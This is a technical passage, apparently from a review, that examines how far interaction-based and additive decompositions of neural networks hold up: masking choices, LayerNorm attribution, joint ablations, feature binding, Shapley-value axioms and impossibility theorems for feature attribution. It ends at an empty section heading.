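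A more direct test is to drop the small components and see how well the rest predict the outputs. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for language models answering multiple-choice questions in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*. Predictions from the largest 3 to 5% of components closely matched the outputs for all masked versions of a question. One of the researchers had also worked on the theorem.

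### How much of the sparsity comes from the fitting

Qin and colleagues used the joint fit described earlier, which splits each output into an AND share and an OR share to make the components sparse. Its loss resembles that of LASSO, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero by penalising their absolute sizes.

The fit can find a shorter description where one exists. For "at least one of ten switches is on", an equal split gives 1,023 AND components of size 1/2 and one OR component of size 1/2, for a total size of 512. Moving the whole output to the OR share reduces the total size to 1.

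But the fit also shortens descriptions of tables with no structure. Ten inputs have 2,046 AND and OR components, which have to satisfy only 1,023 equations. By a standard result in linear programming, at least one of the best solutions has no more than 1,023 nonzero components, whatever the table contains. Finding that half of the components are zero would therefore provide no information about the network. A close match using only 3 to 5% of the components is much sparser than the fit can guarantee.

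The method often includes a second adjustment, for noise. The formula amplifies errors in the table, so small fluctuations can make a sparse table look dense. Ren, Gao and colleagues therefore allow each output to change by up to 4% of the difference between the unmasked and fully masked outputs, and choose these changes using the same loss.

The adjustment changes each output by at most 4% of the difference, but it can shift the component for all ten inputs by as much as 41 times the difference, because that component is a sum of 1,024 outputs with plus and minus signs. A component for five inputs can shift by more than the difference. The adjustment can therefore erase real high-order components as well as noise. Ren, Gao and colleagues applied it both when they counted salient components and when they showed that high-order components were close to zero, which is their evidence for the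 theorem's first condition. The full set of components still matches every original output to within 4% of the difference, so it remains an accurate summary, but it is weaker evidence that the network has no high-order components.

In *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) applied the joint AND–OR fit to networks throughout training. Before training, most of the components' strength was at medium orders. Noise would produce the same pattern, since 672 of the 1,023 nonempty subsets of ten inputs have between four and six members. The first phase of training largely removed these components and strengthened the low-order ones. The fitting procedure was the same at every stage, so it can't alone explain the pattern in trained networks.

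Reported values of the exponent p also vary. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, give an empirical range of 0.9 to 1.2, while Cheng and colleagues give 1.5 to 2. For ten inputs, n^p ranges from about 8 at the lowest value to 100 at the highest, so the choice of p affects estimates of how sparse a network should be.

### Objections to masking

All but one of the outputs in the table come from altered inputs, so the results depend on what replaces a masked input. Suppose a network multiplies its two inputs, which are 3 and 4. If masking sets an input to 0, the only nonzero component is 12, for the pair. If masking sets it to 1, the four outputs are 1, 3, 4 and 12, and the same function has three components instead of one: 2 and 3 for the single inputs, and 6 for the pair.

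Researchers usually mask with an average value. For image patches, Cheng and colleagues use the average colour over all images. For language models, they use a special marker that stands for a hidden word. BERT's original training used such a marker throughout, but the training of many models that generate text did not, so their response to it may be weak evidence of how they handle a missing word.

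A related objection is that masked inputs are unlike those the network normally processes. Of the 1,024 versions of a sentence with ten maskable words, 638 hide at least half of those words. Most of the evidence for sparsity therefore comes from heavily masked sentences, while the explanation is meant to describe how the network handles the intact one. Ren, Gao and colleagues reply that partly hidden inputs are common in practice and that a well-trained network should still classify them with reasonable confidence. They add that their second and third conditions concern averages over many masked versions, which are more stable than individual outputs. The reply is more convincing for images, where objects often hide one another, than for sentences missing half of their content words.

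The small number of inputs is a problem for the theorem in particular, because the theorem concerns how the number of components grows with n, and an experiment with ten inputs can't measure that growth. Ren, Gao and colleagues found that components remained sparse when they enlarged the parts of a digit image from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 pixels. This addresses the worry that the result depends on the size of the parts, but it doesn't show whether components remain sparse with hundreds of parts.

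### Tests with hundreds of inputs

Kang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, developed SPEX to find interactions among up to about 1,000 inputs. No one could compute the full table at that size, so SPEX runs the model on a planned selection of masked inputs, about 20,000 for a text with 100 parts. It then uses a technique from error-correcting codes to identify the few parity terms that best account for the results.

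The SPEX paper scored each explanation on 10,000 random masked versions of the input. Because SPEX estimates its terms from a tiny fraction of all possible masked versions, this tests how well it predicts outputs it wasn't fitted to. On film reviews and two question-answering datasets, SPEX reconstructed the outputs of language models up to 20% more faithfully than methods that give each input a separate score. Separate scores can't represent a phrase such as "never fails", where the two words mean something different together.

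*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of model runs by a factor of about ten. It uses the fact that large interactions are usually accompanied by interactions among subsets of the same inputs. In tests on film reviews and image captions, removing one input at a time from each of the strongest terms produced smaller sets, more than 80% of which were also among the strongest terms. ProxySPEX trains an ensemble of decision trees to imitate the model on masked inputs, then extracts the parity terms from the trees. About 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of the full ensemble, although the reviews had between 256 and 512 words.

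These results make it much harder to attribute sparsity to small tables or to one group's fitting procedure, but they don't directly confirm sparsity for AND components. A parity term for five inputs, when converted into AND components, contributes to all 31 nonempty subsets of those inputs, so 200 parity terms can become many more AND components. Kang and colleagues chose parity terms partly because AND components amplify noise. Their findings support the claim that a short formula can predict a model's outputs on masked inputs, but don't establish which kind of term, if any, corresponds to the model's own steps.

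Both methods also rely on interactions having a particular structure. SPEX can fail when interactions aren't sparse, and ProxySPEX performs worse when interactions are sparse but the large ones don't contain smaller ones. Both papers warn that people may find the resulting interactions hard to read.

### Which sparse components last

If components reflect patterns that a network has learned, they should help to explain when it generalises to new data. He, Zhang and colleagues tested this by training a second network on the test data. They counted a component as generalisable if it was salient in both networks and pushed the output in the same direction. Early in training, the first network lost many non-generalisable components and gained simple, generalisable ones. Later, it added increasingly complex components, which were less often generalisable.

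Cheng and colleagues similarly found that generalisable components were mostly of low order, while those that appeared during overfitting were mostly of medium order. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations*, add that on only some of the training examples, overfitting produces complex components with opposite signs that largely cancel. Cancellation makes η_k small, so the sparsity theorem gives its weakest guarantee for the examples on which the network has overfitted.

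Trivial changes to a prompt can also change the components. Qin and colleagues made edits such as changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" but kept the question and options the same, then compared the components before and after. They called a component unstable if its sign flipped or its size more than doubled or halved. In their case studies, 60 to 80% of the salient components were unstable even when the model gave the same answer. In one example, the component for "lay" and "eggs" went from 0.62 to 0.61, while the one for "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

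Qin and colleagues interpret this as hidden instability in the models. Some of the instability may come from the extraction, since two AND–OR fits can disagree even on the same sentence, as in the earlier BERT experiment. Repeating the fit several times for each prompt would help separate the two explanations. If components varied as much between repeated fits as between prompts, the variation would not be evidence that the model is unstable.

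## When adding components also adds their effects

A representation can equal the sum of its components exactly even when the output doesn't equal the sum of their effects. Suppose the downstream map g computes a single number s from the representation and returns max(0, s − 1). The baseline has s = 0, and two components each raise s by 1. Adding either component alone leaves the output at 0, but adding both raises it to 1.

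The effects of a set of components add if, for every subset T of the set,

g(f_0 + Σ_{k∈T} Δf_k) − g(f_0) = Σ_{k∈T} [g(f_0 + Δf_k) − g(f_0)].

The left side is the effect of adding all the components in T at once, and the right side is the sum of their separate effects. The equation holds for any components if the readout is linear, but for other maps it may hold for some representations and fail for others. In the example, it would hold with a baseline of s = 1, because s would never fall below the threshold. Each component would then raise the output by 1, and both together would raise it by 2.

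Additivity of effects is a different requirement from the additivity of output in the first section, which only required that the components relevant to part of a picture let the generator draw that part. The toy generator's split meets that earlier requirement, but its effects on the left half's brightness don't add. The baseline brightness is 1. The left-half component alone raises it to 3 and the shared component alone raises it to 4, so the separate effects total 5. Together they raise it to 8, an effect of 7. If we treat the components as on-off switches, the inclusion-exclusion formula assigns the extra 2 to the interaction between them. Effects add exactly when all such interactions are zero.

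Researchers often measure effects in the other direction, by removing a component from the full representation. The two directions can give opposite impressions, as three possible outputs show for the same two components:

| Output | Effect of adding one | Effect of adding both | Loss from removing one | Loss from removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, s − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| min(1, s) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
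| s / 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the first row, the output requires both components, so the losses from removing each one separately add up to twice the loss from removing both. In the second row, either component is enough, so removing just one causes no loss, although removing both does. All the measurements agree only in the linear case.

### Normalisation and output scores

Every standard transformer has a non-additive step just before its output. The residual stream is an exact sum, but before a final linear map turns it into a score, or logit, for each possible next word, it passes through a normalisation step. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives the formula for the most common type, LayerNorm:

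LN(z) = γ ⊙ (z − μ(z)) / σ(z) + β.

Here μ is the mean of the vector's entries, σ is their standard deviation, γ and β are learned constants, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Subtracting the mean is linear, but dividing by σ is not, because σ depends on all the components together.

The usual remedy is to calculate σ from the full vector and then treat it as a constant. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) points out that this makes the step linear without changing its result for the given input. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) uses this method to write the logits as a sum over the embeddings, attention layers and feed-forward layers. Researchers call these shares direct logit attributions.

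When the normalisation scale is frozen, the components' contributions add up exactly to the score, but a component's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. Suppose a simplified normalisation divides a vector by its length, and the score is the first entry of the result. The vector (3, 4) has length 5 and a score of 0.6. With the length frozen at 5, the component (3, 0) contributes 0.6 and the component (0, 4) contributes nothing. But removing (0, 4) leaves (3, 0), which has length 3 and a score of 1. The second component therefore lowers the score by 0.4, although its contribution is zero.

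The frozen-scale formula can also give a share of the score to a component that has no effect on it. A component that points in the same direction as the rest of the stream only changes the stream's length, which the normalisation cancels. *READ* (2026) raises this objection for a video classifier, in which 32 to 44% of the direction used to read off a score lay along the stream itself, where small changes have no effect. Using the slope of the score at the final state would fix this only for small changes, but the median block moved the stream by 23.8% of its length, and the first block moved it by 97%. *READ* therefore averages the slope over the change that each block makes.

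*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) measures the size of the problem in GPT-2 small by comparing each attention head's frozen-scale attribution with its direct effect, meaning the effect on the output that doesn't pass through later layers. On 1,000 text sequences, the two differed on average by 49% of the direct effect, with a confidence interval of 30 to 66%. The difference was zero in a version of the model fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, which confirms that the normalisation causes the discrepancy. However, removing LayerNorm makes the attributions exact only for the modified model.

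The errors may matter less for finding important components than for measuring them. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compares readings from the output scores with direct effects for three neurons that help GPT-2 compare numbers, and finds them nearly identical except in magnitude.

Whether to freeze the scale also depends on the experiment. *AtP* (2024) analyses a method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing one activation with another. Freezing the scale reduces the error if the new vector has the same length as the old one, or if the cosine between them is below 1/2. It mostly increases the error when the two vectors are close, as they are for nearly all the components in that work.

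Another option is to report the scale, σ, as a separate factor. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) writes a score as N/σ, up to a constant, where N is an exact sum over the embeddings and the outputs of two attention and two feed-forward layers. When the average score differs between two kinds of input, the ratio of the averages splits into a factor for N and a factor for the scale. Individual layers can then be credited for the change in N but not for the change in scale.

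### Whether images add up

Normalisation concerns the steps after the representation. The representation itself may be additive, meaning that the representation of a combination is the sum of the representations of its parts. If so, the network has turned a nonlinear relationship between pixels and objects into a linear one.

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, tested this on ViT-B/16, an image-recognition transformer. They generated one picture of an elephant, one of a pink ball and one of both, then compared the sum of the first two representations with the third. They did the same with photographs of a dog, a cat and both. Across ten further examples, the cosine similarity between the sum and the combined picture's vector was significantly higher than that between the two separate pictures' vectors (p < 10⁻⁵). The same comparison on raw pixels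 found no significant difference (p ≈ 0.88), so the network's processing must have produced the effect.

However, a network could pass this test without adding anything. Suppose the two separate vectors have equal length and a cosine of 0.5. If the network ignored the ball in the combined picture and returned the elephant's vector, the sum would have a cosine of 0.87 with that output, far above the baseline. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so the test can't distinguish a sum from an average.

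Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, used a stricter measure. They trained image classifiers to recognise two properties of a single object, such as colour and shape, but showed them only some of the possible combinations. They then fitted one vector to each property value and calculated how much of the variance in the representations the sums explained. For a red square, the sum is u_red + u_square. The results depended on the share of combinations in the training data:

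| Combinations in training | Can a linear classifier read the properties? | Additive structure | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Poorly (below 80%) | Absent | Chance level |
| 25 to 75% | Yes (100%) | Emerging | 60 to 80% |
| Over 75% | Yes | Strong (R² above 0.8) | Above 90% on most datasets |

Even with four times as many pictures of the same combinations, accuracy on unseen combinations remained 60 to 80 percentage points lower. The middle row also shows that a network can represent both properties readably without adding them.

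Additive structure makes new combinations easy to handle because a researcher can calculate their vectors:

red square = red circle − blue circle + blue square.

A researcher can chain such steps to work out every unseen combination, provided the known ones link all the values. Uselis and colleagues prove that, if the concept vectors are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to train a perfect linear classifier. With ten colours and ten shapes, that is 20 of the 100 combinations. But the proof assumes that the representation is already additive, and their networks became strongly additive only after training on more than three quarters of the combinations.

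They also used two combinations per value to estimate concept vectors for large pretrained models, including CLIP and DINOv2. On every dataset, the best model classified at least one property with over 90% accuracy, but no model generalised perfectly. CLIP did best on colour and DINOv2 on shape, so additivity seems to vary by property as well as by model. The experiments don't isolate additivity as the cause of generalisation, since more varied training could improve both. For the networks trained from scratch, the researchers used the test combinations to choose the best version, which biases the reported accuracies upward.

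### Removing many parts at once

These image tests compare vectors. To test whether effects add, researchers have to intervene on several components together. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, did this on a large scale. Their components were pieces of the network itself, such as the 22,720 convolutional filters of an image classifier called ResNet-50. For each image, their method has three steps:

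1. Set the weights of a random 5% of the filters to zero and record the margin by which the correct class beats the best wrong one. Repeat this 100,000 times.
2. Fit a linear model that gives each filter a fixed score and predicts the margin from the sum of the scores of the remaining filters.
3. Test the predictions on random sets of filters that the fit did not use.

The average correlation between predicted and actual margins was 0.65. In a smaller network, it was 0.74 with 10% of the filters removed and 0.68 with 15% removed, without refitting the scores. A correlation of 0.65 corresponds to about 42% of the variance, so a sum of fixed effects captures a substantial part of the behaviour but not most of it. Some of the shortfall may come from estimating thousands of scores from limited data rather than from interactions between filters.

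Shah and colleagues also scored each filter by removing it alone from the intact network. The sums of these scores had a correlation of only 0.34 with the effects of removing many filters together, so a filter's effect in the intact network poorly predicts its effect when a thousand others are missing. Despite their limits, the fitted scores were useful for editing the network. Removing eight filters lowered accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% while preserving overall accuracy.

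But random subsets can miss important interactions. If each trial removes a random 5% of components, both members of a particular pair are removed only about once in 400 trials. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) targets components that can replace each other. In the GPT-2 small circuit for completing sentences with the right name, some heads copy the name to the output, and backup heads take over when the primary ones fail. Removing eleven primary and backup heads together reduced the margin for the right name by 1.30, from 2.57. The effects of removing each head alone added up to only 0.67. For eleven random heads, the effects were approximately additive.

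Neurons can compensate in a similar way. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) identifies two neurons central to the verdicts of each of two language models, along with four secondary neurons. Disabling both central neurons made all four secondary ones contribute to the verdict, and more strongly than disabling either central neuron alone did.

The effect of removing components together can also be smaller than the sum of their separate effects. *Accordion* (2026) studies a language model that runs some of its layers a second time. Removing the second pass from layers 7 to 9, one layer at a time, produced increases in prediction loss that add up to 24.65 thousandths of a nat per token (a nat is a unit of information). Removing all three second passes at once raised the loss by only 8.07 thousandths. Across four groups of adjacent layers, the joint increase was 15 to 33% of the sum, while for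 four groups of layers spaced further apart it was 96 to 103%. One plausible explanation is that adjacent repetitions depend on one another, as in the first row of the opening table, so losing one already destroys much of the group's benefit.

Effects can be nearly additive even when nothing guarantees it. Delisle and Tan split each of 50 important sparse-autoencoder components into a part along the dominant direction and a part perpendicular to it, which sum exactly to the component. In nine language models, the total loss from removing the parts separately was between 88% and 112% of the loss from removing whole components. These totals cover all 50 components, so larger deviations for individual components may have cancelled out.

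Steering a model's behaviour is another test, because it adds vectors to the activations instead of removing them. According to *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026), earlier studies found that adding several vectors at the same layer could be destructive, and that adding them at separate layers worked better.

Part of this interference arises before any nonlinear step. *ORBIT* (2026) reports a cosine of −0.45 between the vectors for "concise" and "expert" at one layer, and 0.46 between those for "casual" and "empathetic". If each vector has length 1, adding the first pair moves the activation 0.55 along either direction instead of the intended 1, while adding the second pair moves it 1.46. However, *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) concludes that plain addition works reliably when researchers choose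 the right layer and strength for each attribute.

### Which colour belongs to which shape

A sum has no order, so some information can't survive plain addition. If a network represented a scene as the sum of its colours and shapes, "red circle, blue square" and "blue circle, red square" would have the same vector:

red + circle + blue + square.

*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) gives the example of a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck. Klindt and colleagues concede that this "binding problem" is a key challenge for their account. The experiments by Uselis and colleagues used pictures of single objects, which avoids the problem.

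One reply is to add a component for each combination, such as "red and circle together", like the interaction components described earlier. The sum would again be exact, but ten colours and ten shapes would require up to 100 extra components. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a more economical scheme, in which the network multiplies the vectors for the two objects by different matrices before adding them:

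r = A(red + circle) + B(blue + square).

Swapping the colours now changes r. If A and B are random rotations and the original feature vectors are nearly perpendicular, a later layer can still read each feature with little error. The representation is still a sum of feature vectors, but its components are now "red in the first position" and "blue in the second position" instead of "red" and "blue".

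This keeps the representation additive but makes it harder to interpret. A sparse autoencoder trained on such representations would probably find two vectors for every concept, one per position, which Wattenberg and Viégas call "echo features". In their hypothetical example, a layer adds a transformed copy of the previous word's vector to the current word's vector. A toxic previous word and a toxic current word then produce different vectors, and later layers may respond to them differently. The vector that best detects toxicity may therefore not be the best one for reducing it.

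Attention layers perform a similar operation, but their matrices have low rank and need not be close to rotations, and the network also contains nonlinear steps. Wattenberg and Viégas therefore leave open whether real networks behave this way. They also mention a mechanism in which the network binds items by giving them a shared label vector. A sum of concepts would describe this mechanism even less well, because the label vector would be a component of the sum without representing any concept.

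A broader objection is that networks may store some information in products of features. *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) looked for such information in the language model OpenLLaMA-3B. The study trained a sparse autoencoder with 50,000 features, then used the feature values to predict what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The predictor had a linear part and a part that multiplied pairs of features. It reduced the reconstruction error by 23.4%, but 95.5% of that improvement came from the linear part.

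When Claflin trained all the parts together and measured errors in the model's output, the linear part alone reduced them by 50.9%, and both parts together reduced them by 51.9%. He also found one learned product feature whose effect on formal and informal words depended on how emotional the words were (p = 0.027). This suggests some non-additive structure exists, but a single feature with a modest p-value is weak evidence that such structure is widespread. The method tests only products of pairs, so it could miss more complicated relationships.

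### Decomposing contributions instead of activations

If effects don't add, a researcher can decompose the output change itself into numbers that do. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, take this approach with a method called CODEC. They adapt Integrated Gradients, a technique that gradually changes the input from a baseline to the real picture and tracks the output along the way. If α measures progress from 0 to 1, y is the output and A_j is the activation of hidden unit j, then the unit's contribution is

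C_j = ∫ (∂y/∂A_j) × (dA_j/dα) dα.

At each step, the formula multiplies the change in the unit's activation by the output's sensitivity to that unit. By the chain rule, the contributions of all units in a layer add up to the total change in the output.

If both components in the threshold example grow steadily from zero to full strength, the output stays flat for the first half of the path and then rises equally with each component, so each contributes 0.5. For min(1, s), the output rises during the first half instead, and each component again contributes 0.5. The contributions are the same and sum exactly to 1 in both cases, even though the first output requires both components and the second requires only one.

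CODEC then looks for groups of units that act together. Melander and colleagues calculated the contributions of channels (groups of units that apply the same filter across an image) in ResNet-50 for 50,000 images, using the score of each image's top class as the output. They trained a sparse autoencoder on these contributions instead of the activations. The exact sum applies only to the original contributions, not to the autoencoder's reconstruction, which explained about 85% of their variance. Even the sum of the original contributions is approximate in practice, because the researchers approximated the integral using ten steps.

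A strongly active channel can lower the score of the correct class or have no effect on it, which is visible in its contribution but not in its activation. At every layer examined, fewer channels had large contributions than had large activations. The groups CODEC found also corresponded more closely to image classes, especially in the middle layers. Removing the 2% of channels most prominent in two groups associated with black widow spiders greatly reduced the network's accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Across classes, selecting channels this way required fewer removals than selecting them by activation.

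A neuron's contribution can be small because large effects cancel. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides each neuron's contribution among all the routes from input to output that pass through it. The routes' contributions sum exactly to the neuron's, and the neurons' contributions in each layer sum exactly to the change in output. In a small network that recognised handwritten digits, one neuron was highly active for pictures of a 3 but contributed little to the score for "3". Some of the 16,384 routes from that neuron to the output made large positive or negative contributions, which nearly cancelled. Because the number of routes grows exponentially with depth, the researchers also developed a search for the strongest ones and tested it on networks with up to 12 hidden layers.

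Contributions can sum exactly without predicting the effects of removing units. Liu and colleagues note that their formula gives the same value as an older measure, neuron conductance, for a single neuron, and the same value as CODEC for a channel. In Shah and colleagues' comparison, sums of neuron conductance correlated poorly with the actual effects of removing random sets of components in all three image classifiers. Their test zeroed weights, whereas the contributions describe a gradual change in the input, so the mismatch isn't an error in either method. But a researcher who wants to predict the effect of removing a group of components has to fit or test that prediction separately.

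## What the same requirements prove for explanations of outputs

Feature attribution methods divide a network's output score among its inputs, such as pixels or words, instead of among internal components. Both requirements have older counterparts in this field, and researchers have proved more about what those counterparts guarantee.

### Shapley's axioms and their descendants

The counterparts come from game theory. Suppose v(S) is the amount that a group S of players can earn together. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the total among the players. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, lists four conditions that single out this division:

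- *Efficiency:* the shares add up to what all the players earn together.
- *Symmetry:* interchangeable players get equal shares.
- *Null player:* a player who never adds anything gets nothing.
- *Additivity:* a player's share in the sum of two games is the sum of that player's shares in each game.

To apply the Shapley value to a network, researchers treat the inputs as players. They define v(S) as the change in the output when they start with every input masked and reveal only those in S.

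Shapley's efficiency axiom is completeness when applied to a network's output, and *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) treats the two words as synonyms. Shapley's additivity axiom is much less similar to linear additivity. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* writes the axiom as φ_i(v + u) = φ_i(v) + φ_i(u), where v and u are two different games. If an ensemble adds the scores of two networks, a pixel's share for the ensemble must equal the sum of its shares for the two networks. Linear additivity concerns subsets of parts within one network, and Shapley's axiom puts no condition on those.

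*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, which CODEC adapts. Each input's share is its difference from its baseline value multiplied by the output's average slope with respect to that input along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input. The shares add up to F(x) − F(x′), where F is the network, x the input and x′ the baseline. This property is called completeness. The paper shows why it matters with the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so a method that uses only the slope at the input gives x no credit, whereas completeness with a baseline of 0 requires a credit of 1.

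Integrated gradients also satisfy linearity, which extends Shapley's additivity to weighted sums of networks.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which treats an explanation as a small model of its own:

g(z) = φ_0 + Σ φ_i z_i,

where z_i is 1 if input i is visible and 0 if it isn't. Their version of completeness is local accuracy, which requires g to equal the network's output when every input is visible. They add two further conditions. Missingness gives absent inputs a score of zero. Under consistency, if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are visible, its score must not fall. Only the Shapley values satisfy all three, a result that *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) restates and proves in detail.

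### How the Shapley value shares an interaction

The inclusion-exclusion formula writes any game as a sum of interactions I(T), each of which pays out only when all of T is present. Take one such interaction alone. Players outside T are null players and get nothing. Players inside T are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, and efficiency makes those shares add up to I(T). Each member therefore gets I(T)/|T|, where |T| is the number of members. Additivity lets a researcher repeat this for every interaction and sum the results:

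φ_i = Σ I(T)/|T|, over all sets T that contain i.

*HarsanyiNet* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the formula with a model that predicts income. If age takes part in one interaction with occupation, one with education, and one with both occupation and marital status, its score is half of the first plus half of the second plus a third of the last.

Splitting each interaction equally among its inputs gives shares that sum to the full output, but their sum can be wrong when only some inputs are present. Suppose the output is 1 when both of two inputs are present and 0 otherwise. The only nonzero interaction is I({1, 2}) = 1, so each input gets ½. The sum is correct for both inputs together, but for one input alone the explanation predicts ½, while the true output is 0. As with CODEC's contributions, the shares would be the same if either input were enough to produce an output of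 1, or if each input independently contributed ½.

With ten inputs, sharing reduces 1,023 interactions to ten scores. Lundberg and Lee's second theorem shows that these scores, the Shapley values, are the coefficients of g in its weighted least-squares fit to the network's outputs on all 1,024 masked versions. The fully masked and fully visible versions have infinite weight, so the fit has to be exact for only those two.

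An interaction can also cancel an input's own contribution to its score. Liu and Hiabu (2026) warn in *Beyond Additive Decompositions* that an input with a score of zero can still be active. Suppose the first input contributes 1 by itself, the second contributes nothing by itself, and their interaction is −2. The first input gets half of the interaction, so its score is 1 − 1 = 0. Yet revealing it raises the output from 0 to 1 when the second input is masked, and lowers it from 0 to −1 when the second is visible.

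### Complete methods that disagree

Sundararajan and colleagues themselves give an example where two complete methods divide credit differently. The function is min(x₁, x₂), the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Along the straight line between them, x₁ is the smaller value, so integrated gradients give it all the credit. The Shapley value gives each variable ½, because neither raises the minimum unless the other rises too. Both sets of credits sum to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one.

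Even the Shapley value is unique only for a given v(S). Suppose a model returns x₁, and x₂ always equals x₁ in the dataset. Both inputs are 1 and their averages are 0. If v({2}) is the model's expected output given x₂, it is 1, because x₁ must equal x₂. Each input then gets ½. If masking instead replaces x₁ independently of x₂, v({2}) is 0, so x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the first way, but several of their approximations assume independent inputs, which leads to the second. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) states that the two definitions agree only when the inputs are independent. It concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

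### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that someone who uses complete and linear attributions, such as SHAP and integrated gradients, to infer a model's behaviour may do no better than random guessing.

Models with one input are enough to see why. Each model in this table has a baseline of 0 and an input of 1:

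| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Effect of a small increase from 1, per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| x² | 0 | 1 | 1 | +2 |
| min(1, 2x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5x − 4x² | 0 | 1 | 1 | −3 |

Completeness forces the attribution to be 1 in every row, because the output rises by 1 and x is the only input. The attribution therefore can't show whether a small increase in x would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. Completeness can also force a score of 0 when the output is sensitive to x. The model 4x(1 − x) returns 0 at both points, so x gets a score of 0, although at x = 1 the output falls at a rate of 4 per unit increase in x.

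The same construction works for any one input of a model with several inputs. If the model is a sum of functions of single inputs, SHAP and integrated gradients both attribute to each input the change in its own function.

Suppose a user must say whether a small increase would raise or lower the output. Someone who guesses at random, saying "raise" with probability q whatever the model, is right with probability q when the answer is "raise" and 1 − q when it is "lower", so the two success rates add up to 1. By the theorem, the two rates also add up to at most 1 for any rule that turns complete and linear attributions into answers, if each rate is measured on the model with that answer for which the rule does worst. In the table, any rule gives the same answer for x and for 5x − 4x², so increasing its success rate on one lowers its success rate on the other.

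The argument requires a class of models that can combine almost any behaviour near the input with compensating behaviour elsewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues call such classes "moderately rich" and say neural networks easily qualify. The baseline must also involve points outside the neighbourhood the user asks about, since otherwise the model would have nowhere to compensate.

The theorems cover questions about what would happen if an input changed. These questions arise when describing a model's local behaviour, checking whether it relies on a spurious feature, and in algorithmic recourse, which means working out what a person could change to get a different decision. The theorems don't cover how far the output is from its baseline value, which completeness gives by definition. They also concern the worst case, so attributions may be more informative about the models that training produces.

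Bilodeau and colleagues recommend making the question concrete and then evaluating the model directly. For the last row of the table, one more evaluation is enough to answer the question. The output at x = 1.01 is about 0.97, so it falls.

SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions, and the theorem shows how little follows from satisfying them. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as a different claim, that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions at once. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a machine-checked proof, does prove that some conditions conflict, but "complete" there means that a ranking orders every pair of features. When two features carry nearly the same information, equally good models can rank them in opposite orders. No single ranking can then order the pair, stay the same for all these models and agree with each of them.

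### Scores for groups of inputs

One response to the ½ example is to give scores to groups as well as to single inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) measured the error that results from scoring only single inputs. Its insertion error for a subset S is the gap between the true effect of revealing S and the sum of the scores whose groups lie entirely in S. In the terms used earlier, this is how far the output is from linear additivity under the AND rule.

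In the ½ example, with scores a and b for the two inputs, the total error over all subsets is

|a| + |b| + |1 − a − b|,

which can't be less than 1. The Shapley scores reach this minimum, with errors of ½ for each input alone and none for the pair. But so do two scores of zero, which make no error for single inputs and an error of 1 for the pair. Completeness here only determines where the error falls. A single score of 1 for the pair would remove it.

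You et al. prove a lower bound for a larger case, a sum of two products that share some of their inputs. In their calculations, the bound grew exponentially with the number of inputs. They call such inputs "correlated", but the difficulty comes from the target function multiplying them together, not from statistical correlation in the data. They also prove that a polynomial with m terms needs at most m groups for zero error, provided the groups match the terms.

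Their own system learns the groups with an attention module, which selects up to 20 groups, each with the top 20% of the image patches or words. For each group, a frozen pretrained network scores the input with everything outside the group masked, and a second module weights the scores. The prediction is exactly the weighted sum of these scores, and You and colleagues call this kind of explanation faithful by construction.

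The claim is true of the final sum, but the network that scores each group remains as opaque as before. The groups and weights also depend on the whole input, so hiding part of a picture can change the terms for the rest of it. The sum that explains one picture therefore may not predict the output for masked versions of it, and the insertion error measures this mismatch.

### Products instead of sums

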